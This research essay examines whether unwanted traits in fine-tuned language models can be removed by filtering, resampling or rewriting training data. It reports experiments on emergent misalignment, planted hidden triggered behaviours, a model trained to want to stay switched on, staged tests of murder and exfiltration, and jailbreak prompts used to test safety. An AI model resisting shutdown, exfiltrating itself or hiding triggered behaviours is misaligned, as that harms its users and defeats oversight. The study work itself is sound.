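Taken at face value, this is a rewriting experiment with a perfect judge. No mild cases could be missed, and the words, prompts and number of examples stayed the same. The student still used bold, so a trait can appear in a student whose SFT answers never display it. Judge errors, which are usually suspected when filtering fails, can't explain this result.

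The result is less informative about the rewriting a developer would do to remove distress or a tolerance of harm. Stripping asterisks leaves the headings, lists and short labelled points that tend to go with them, and a model that learned during pretraining to bold such labels may still do so. The test did not use a different author or a paraphrase of the whole answer. It also provides little evidence about dispositions, which may depend on different parts of a response.

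Removing a marker is also weaker than training on an answer that shows the opposite behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of an SFT dataset, then either deleted those examples or kept their prompts and replaced the responses with ones written to encourage or discourage a behaviour. On WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful requests, the original OLMo2-7B model scored 0.94 for safety. Deleting the selected examples gave scores of 0.93 and 0.95, depending on which end of the influence ranking they came from. Replacing their responses with ones that discouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.66 and 0.51. Doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.68, so much of the effect came from the new responses themselves.

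Responses that encouraged refusal helped less. They raised the WildGuard score only to 0.95, and the score on XSTest, which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. But the experiment shows that a small number of contradicting answers can outweigh the rest of the data, even where deletion has almost no effect.

This makes the bold result harder to explain. The answers with bold stripped out should have worked as examples against using bold, because the loss lowered the asterisk's probability each time the student predicted an asterisk where the training text had a letter. Either the student's tendency to use bold is unusually robust to this, or something about the experiment hid the effect.

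One reader, who had Claude attempt a quick replication, suspected the second. In the replication, removing bold from the right data reduced the model's use of it. The reader understood Rosser and Lee to have edited only the coding examples, whereas the post describes removing the asterisks from the training data. If the reader is right, the student had still seen bold in other answers, and the judge was far from perfect. The replication also found that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of answers when given the standard chat format, compared with 29% in the original study. The reader warned that the replication could be off in subtle ways, perhaps because it used different questions. Until someone settles which data was edited, the bold test is weak support for any general claim about rewriting.

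### Bad financial advice, which the judge could remove

Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could find harmful examples in a dataset that contained them. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. Models trained on such advice often become misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The ordinary examples alone don't cause it. They then used each method to delete 6,000 examples from the mixture.

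| Method | Financial examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge's prompt differed from the one in the Olmo experiments only in its description of the behaviour, so a poor judge probably doesn't explain all the failures. EK-FAC did badly even though it deleted more of the bad advice than the activation method. Luo and colleagues also used EK-FAC to choose their examples, which may partly explain why deletion had so little effect in their refusal test when Rosser and Lee could filter refusal out.

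Like the liberal lean, emergent misalignment probably draws on something the model already had, since nothing in the financial advice explains how to be malicious about other subjects. Loos and Eberle (2026) offer evidence for this in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on 12 tasks, then let the original model write answers using the fine-tuned model's stored internal representation of the prompt. Habits such as answering in German carried over to the original model, as did much of the misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, a Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's representations throughout, and 0% of the time on its own. Skills such as converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation mostly did not carry over. Loos and Eberle suggest that for habits and dispositions,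 LoRA may work like steering and activate behaviour the model can already express.

The two cases differ in which examples contain the trigger. Only the financial examples brought out misalignment, and a judge could recognise them by reading. Nearly all of the 6,000 harmless chat answers remained to train the student as an ordinary assistant. The trigger for the liberal lean seems to be present in every competent answer, including answers about code.

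Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a result that also fits this pattern, from DPO, a form of preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The pairs responsible were easy to recognise, because the answer marked as better complied and the other refused. Deleting the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, reduced this behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%, and leaving out data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced it by 84%. These percentages don't carry over to SFT, because DPO pushes directly against the rejected answer and SFT doesn't, but here too the source was a limited set of visibly bad examples.

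### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their failures. The first is that mid-training has already given Olmo one or more assistant characters with these behaviours, and SFT selects among them. The second is that SFT teaches the behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data.

A reader who had worked on phantom transfer suggested a combination, in which scattered features that nobody can interpret raise the weight of one character. One of the post's authors doubted that phantom transfer works this way and thought an expert on Catholicism could see a slight lean in every document of the Catholic dataset. Another reader pointed out that much of Olmo's mid-training data resembles its final SFT data. That fits the first explanation, but it also limits the result, since a student that has already seen similar answers has less to learn from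 SFT. (A complaint that the title was misleading led an author to agree that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data.)

To address the overlap, Rosser and Lee repeated parts of the study on Olmo before mid-training. If mid-training supplies the behaviours, SFT should have to teach this earlier model more of them, so deletion should work better and training on coding problems should bring back less of them. Both predictions held to some extent. Deletion was somewhat more effective for the two behaviours tested, especially for validation of feelings at 10%, and the model trained on a narrow slice differed more from the model trained on everything.

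The improvement is only partial, and some of it may be spurious. This version of Olmo could not act as an assistant at all before SFT, needed four times as much training, and often scored lower on a behaviour when it was also a worse assistant. A deletion that only damages the assistant would therefore look like a success on the behaviour test. The deletion that still failed may have done so because ordinary pretraining text contains enough of the behaviours, or because faint signals in the SFT answers carry them, but the experiment does not show which.

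Validation of feelings doesn't fit the first explanation well. Rosser and Lee's tests indicate that SFT taught it, and only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Deleting 2,500 selected examples should have been more than enough. The judge's instructions may be part of the reason it wasn't. The judge had to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference to the user. That is a sensible way to search for subtle causes, but it could rank a compliant coding answer above one that comforts somebody. Deleting the 50 or so examples by keyword would be an easy check.

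Rosser and Lee's results may also depend on their small training setup. Their model gave usable answers half as often as the published Olmo, which did so 98% of the time. Loos and Eberle found that with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, habits depended less on the altered representation of the prompt and more on the changed weights. A full SFT run might therefore teach behaviours that a brief LoRA run only activates, and deletion might work better on the taught ones.

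### Trying a teacher without the trait

A developer can find out whether the teacher matters before spending anything on resampling or rewriting. Google DeepMind's comparison of training pipelines suggests the procedure:

1. Choose another model that does not show the trait on the test in question.
2. Have it answer the same prompts, and train a fresh copy of the student on its answers.
3. Test this student and the student of the original teacher for the trait, and check that both give usable answers about equally often.

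If the trait is just as strong with a different teacher, the original teacher is not its source, and cleaning that teacher's answers is unlikely to help. This seemed true of Gemini's distress under criticism, which hardly changed when the teacher did. If the trait disappears, the choice of answers matters, and it is worth finding out which ones are responsible.

When switching teachers only partly reduces the trait, the size of the drop is a rough ceiling on what removing the original teacher's influence can achieve. For example, if 40% of responses show the trait after training on the original teacher and 30% after training on the other one, removing everything the original teacher contributes would lower the rate by about 10 percentage points. Lowering it further would require answers that actively contradict the trait, like those Luo and colleagues wrote, or a change to something other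 than the answers.

A trait may remain because pretraining fixed it firmly or because the prompts didn't cover the situation in which it appears. Adding prompts from that situation, with answers from the trait-free model, would help show which explanation is right. If the trait then goes away, the prompts had been missing that situation.

If a trait disappears when a second teacher's answers replace the first's, that does not prove the first teacher taught it. The student may already have had the trait, with the first teacher's answers bringing it out and the second's keeping it hidden. Hahm and colleagues' models would seem to lose their habit of discouraging friendships if the second teacher explained science without talking like a duck, but the habit would return when someone asked them to talk like one. Merely instructing those models to show the harmless behaviour brought out the hidden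 one in 45 to 56% of responses.

Hahm and colleagues also tried removing a trait the student already had before the final fine-tuning. They trained the model to give lower probability to 1,000 answers that displayed the hidden behaviour, then fine-tuned it on the harmless behaviour as before. The hidden behaviour no longer appeared in any of the sampled responses. However, the researchers had planted these behaviours and could describe them exactly, and a trait that a model picked up from trillions of tokens of ordinary text may be harder to remove.

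## What resampling and rewriting cost

Resampled outputs still come from the teacher, so the main drawback of resampling is the extra computation. Rewriting and replacement use another model, which may also reduce the student's ability. Part of that loss is expected when the other model is weaker, because it writes worse solutions. But students can also get worse after training on answers from much stronger models.

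### Ability lost to another model's answers

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to improve the competitive programming of Qwen3-8B, a student model that had already learned to reason at length before answering. The much larger teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 80,000 programming questions, and the student trained on those answers for up to nine passes. The student got worse on all four programming benchmarks. The table shows its percentage scores on three of them for each source of training answers.

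| Who wrote the training answers | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no further training) | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| The teacher | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| The student, with the teacher's answer as a reference | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| The student, best of five as scored by the teacher | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher and student in alternation | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

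Choosing among the student's own answers did little harm, but it also taught the student almost nothing.

De la Fuente and Conmy, who gave Qwen3.5-4B a concern for animals or an interest in staying switched on, found a similar loss in their rewriting experiments. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the untrained student answered 73 to 74% correctly. It answered 57 to 60% correctly after training on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 67 to 69% after training on answers rewritten by itself or a larger Qwen model. The loss was greater when the text was less predictable to the student, although this comparison can't separate predictability from other differences between the rewriters. The student's own rewrites had no clear advantage on samples of 400 questions each from a general knowledge test and a mathematics test, so the size of the loss depends on the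 test.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, lost more, falling from 70% to 48% on the science questions after training on 9,963 Claude Opus answers that expressed a philosophy of impermanence meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. The model often never reached a final answer. In a run that trained all the weights, it gave a usable final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before training. A longer response limit would not have helped, and accuracy also fell on the questions it finished.

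### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

A plausible explanation is that the student copies a style of reasoning it cannot use well. Reinforcement learning trained it to solve problems with its own habits of phrasing, checking and splitting a problem into steps. SFT on another model's answers replaces those habits with the other model's, but doesn't include the training that made them effective for that model.

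Experiments with ordinary chat requests support this. Researchers trained several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on other models' answers, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice knowledge questions, which need only one token to answer. Some did much worse at mathematics that requires long reasoning, especially on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference. Training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also harmed Qwen students, so imitating a less capable teacher can't be the whole explanation. Training on lists of numbers did much less damage, even though the lists were harder for the students to predict.

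A little retraining usually undid most of the damage. The researchers retrained the student on answers to general chat requests that it had generated before it was trained on the other model's data. Those answers could hardly have retaught it advanced mathematics, so the student must still have had that ability. Recovery was less complete for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the researchers trained all of its weights.

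Two other results suggest that poor training choices account for some reported losses. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models that had only been pretrained on long reasoning, and found that scores on several unrelated tests dipped early, then rose above their starting level with longer training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that plain SFT keeps far more of a model's earlier abilities if the developer also checks them when choosing training settings. Too little training is unlikely to explain the result of Huang and colleagues, who allowed nine passes. But they used one learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have done less harm.

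The effect on reasoning also depends on the student's starting point. When Huang and colleagues trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-8B on the same teacher's answers, it improved but stayed well below the finished model. Most students in the trait experiments of Google DeepMind and Conmy were also pretrained-only and had few reasoning habits to lose. A developer who fine-tunes a finished reasoning model has more reason to worry about damaging its reasoning.

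### Rewriting in the student's own style

If unfamiliar text causes the loss, the student can write the training answers itself. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat each question with its original answer and asked it to rewrite the answer in its own words. For mathematics problems, they kept the original answer if the rewrite changed the final result. Training on the original examples of tool use lowered the model's score on a separate programming test from 13.4 to 9.8. Training on the rewritten examples instead raised it to 15.2, and the model also learned to use the tools slightly better.

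Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed the student the original solution only when it needed help:

1. The student attempts each mathematics problem ten times, and one of its correct solutions goes into the dataset.
2. If all ten fail, the student reads the original solution and tries ten more times.
3. If those fail too, the original solution goes into the dataset unchanged.

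Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 23.2% after training on the original solutions, and 30.3% after training on the new mixture. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 15.4% before training, 11.4% after training on the original solutions, and 19.1% after training on the mixture.

An instruction to rewrite can itself produce unnatural text, because a model writes differently when it has a reference answer in front of it. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, therefore used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter. A rewrite earns a reward only if its result and reasoning pass a check. It earns more if it differs from the other attempts and if the original student would have been likely to write it with only the question in view. For a rewrite $\tilde y$ of the answer to question $x$, the measure of unfamiliarity is

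$$\ell(x,\tilde y)=-\frac{1}{|\tilde y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tilde y|}\log p_0\left(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the student before fine-tuning. A lower value means more familiar text. The table compares the methods on Mistral-7B, with average scores in percent.

| Training data | Mathematics | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Original solutions | 16.4 | 32.8 |
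| Student rewrites every solution | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| Student tries first, then rewrites | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 16.5 | 37.6 |

The trained rewriter kept the full gain in mathematics and avoided more than half of the loss in general performance. *RAFT* (2026) also has the original model rewrite each answer, then filters the rewrites for meaning and uses several models to choose among them.

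Rewriting from a reference does not always help, as the third row of the programming table shows. A model that has already seen the answer may take shortcuts in its reasoning, and training on that text may then make it reason less carefully. Huang and colleagues got their best result by having both models write each answer. The student begins with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see", the teacher continues with the part that solves the problem, and they keep alternating. Each writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where the other model should take over. The student also writes the final answer after the reasoning.

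### What a familiar style leaves in

These rewriting methods are designed to preserve ability, and their published tests don't measure whether a teacher's trait reaches the student. Yang and colleagues came closest, by measuring whether the student, Llama, kept its own safety training. They sent it harmful requests with added text designed to get past its refusals. Llama responded safely to 88.9% of them before fine-tuning and 52.7% after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions answered by an older OpenAI model. Rewriting the Alpaca answers raised this to 86.2%. On Dolly, another instruction set, rewriting raised the safe share from 26.5% to 72.7%.

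So a student that rewrites its own training data can keep a good disposition, and presumably a bad one just as well. The result is also little evidence of whether rewriting removes a teacher's trait, because nobody had planted one in the answers.

How much of the teacher's text survives depends on the method. In the dataset that Zhao and colleagues built for Qwen, the student solved about 60% of the problems alone, so those solutions contain nothing from the original author. It solved another 24% when shown the original solution. The remaining 16%, which were the hardest problems, kept the original text. With a teacher like Gemma, which expresses despair when things go wrong, the distress could be concentrated in those problems, so this fallback is a poor choice for a developer who wants to remove a trait.

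Leaving out failed rewrites may have little effect on the student model's performance. When Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model only on the 37,483 successful rewrites out of 50,000, its mathematics average fell from 21.1% to 20.3%, and its general average rose slightly.

Alternating authorship removes even less. In the programming experiment, the teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens and chose what to try. The student's connecting phrases might replace some divergence tokens, but a trait that shows in the teacher's decisions would remain.

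The rewriter whose style best protects the student's ability may also be the one most able to pass on a hidden signal. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, a biased copy of the student passed on such a signal. An unmodified copy is a safer rewriter, because any disposition it adds is one the student already has.

De la Fuente and Conmy's student models picked up weaker traits from their own rewrites than from GPT-4.1's, which gives some support for having the student rewrite text that already carries a trait. Heavier rewriting can lower accuracy, though. When Prasanna and colleagues paraphrased whole solutions, an inherited animal preference fell from 34% to 5%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 78% to 53%. Paraphrasing in chunks reduced the preference to 11% and accuracy to 73%.

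### Recovering ability without recovering the trait

A developer can also use the other model's answers and repair the damage with some of the student's own. de la Fuente and Conmy tested this on the Qwen3-32B model that had learned from Claude's answers about impermanence. Training on those answers had a benefit worth preserving, because it had cut the average rate of misbehaviour from over 40% to about 2% in two staged scenarios, one testing for murder and the other for exfiltration (secretly moving data or the model itself out of a system).

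They took 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to general requests and added them to the training data in two ways:

| Training | Science questions correct | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | about 2% |
| Qwen's answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Qwen's answers added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in the answers restored most of the ability and kept the improvement in behaviour, while adding them afterwards restored the ability but also brought back the misbehaviour. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The science score also depended on which model wrote the extra answers. It was 39% when Claude Sonnet answered the general requests, compared with 72% when Qwen answered the same requests in the matching run.

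The misbehaviour that returned was Qwen's own, and Qwen had written the recovery data. If a developer uses another model's answers to suppress a trait the student already had, training on the student's old answers may therefore bring the trait back, even when none of those answers shows it. If the trait came from the teacher, training on the old answers might weaken it, since later training can reduce the effects of earlier training. In a further test, continued training on Qwen's own answers erased as much as 88% of the improvement in one model, but at most 39% in another that had been trained on documents about the philosophy before its SFT. Each figure comes from a single training run.

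The trait doesn't always return. In other experiments, researchers trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to show fifteen behaviours, each in response to a specific trigger. They suppressed the behaviours by training the copies on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained them briefly on answers from the copy that still had the behaviour. This often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the behaviour, and the best results came after only about 320 answers. The recovery prompts did not contain the triggers, so a disposition that affects ordinary answers might return more easily. A small recovery set is therefore the safer choice.

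Leaving the most surprising tokens out of the loss is another partial fix. When de la Fuente and Conmy excluded the 5% of Claude's tokens that Qwen found least likely, the science score rose from 48% to 63%, while misbehaviour rose only from about 2% to 4%. The trained behaviour survived, so a developer could not rely on this method to keep out an unwanted trait.

### Sampling and judging 20,000 prompts

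The number of model calls needed for resampling depends mostly on the pass rate. The table shows the expected number of answers the teacher must write for 20,000 prompts, assuming they all have the same pass rate. Each answer also needs a call to the judge, so the total number of calls is twice the number shown.

| Pass rate | Answers drawn, no limit | Answers drawn, limit of eight per prompt | Prompts still without an answer after eight | Answers left if the developer draws once and deletes |
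|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21,053 | 21,053 | 0 | 19,000 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 39,844 | 78 | 10,000 |
| 16% | 125,000 | 94,016 | 4,958 | 3,200 |

At a 95% pass rate, resampling means generating about 5% more answers than drawing once per prompt and deleting the failures. At 16%, resampling with no limit on retries means generating over six times as many, but it also yields over six times as many accepted answers, so the number generated per accepted answer is the same. Long reasoning makes the extra generation substantial. If answers average 5,000 tokens, collecting 20,000 accepted answers at a 16% pass rate requires 125,000 attempts, or 625 million tokens for the teacher to write and the judge to read. One training pass over the final dataset covers 100 million tokens.

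Some prompts may never produce an acceptable answer. Suppose the overall pass rate is 95% because 1,000 prompts always fail and the other 19,000 always pass. With a limit of eight answers per prompt, the developer draws 27,000 answers and still has no acceptable answer for 1,000 prompts. If the pass rate is 16% because only 3,200 prompts always pass and the rest always fail, the developer draws 137,600 answers and fills only those 3,200 prompts. Without a limit, resampling would never end in either case. Failures seemed to cluster on certain prompts in Dang and colleagues' data.

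The mathematics data of Zhao and colleagues give a real example, although they checked answers for correctness rather than for a trait. The student model, Qwen, made ten attempts at each of 48,006 problems and ten more at the 19,254 it had not solved. That is about 673,000 answers, or 14 per problem. Even so, it never solved 7,634 of the problems.

Rewriting needs fewer attempts if the rewriter is reliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 53% to 77% of rewrites passed the check, depending on the method and model. If every new attempt had the same chance of passing, 20,000 accepted rewrites would take about 26,000 to 37,000 attempts. Training the rewriter takes additional computation, because it draws on a separate set of 50,000 problems and involves generating ten candidates for each problem used.

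When none of the teacher's answers to a prompt pass, a developer can use a different model to answer that prompt. If this happened for 1,000 of 20,000 prompts, 95% of the data would still come from the original teacher, which should limit the loss of ability.
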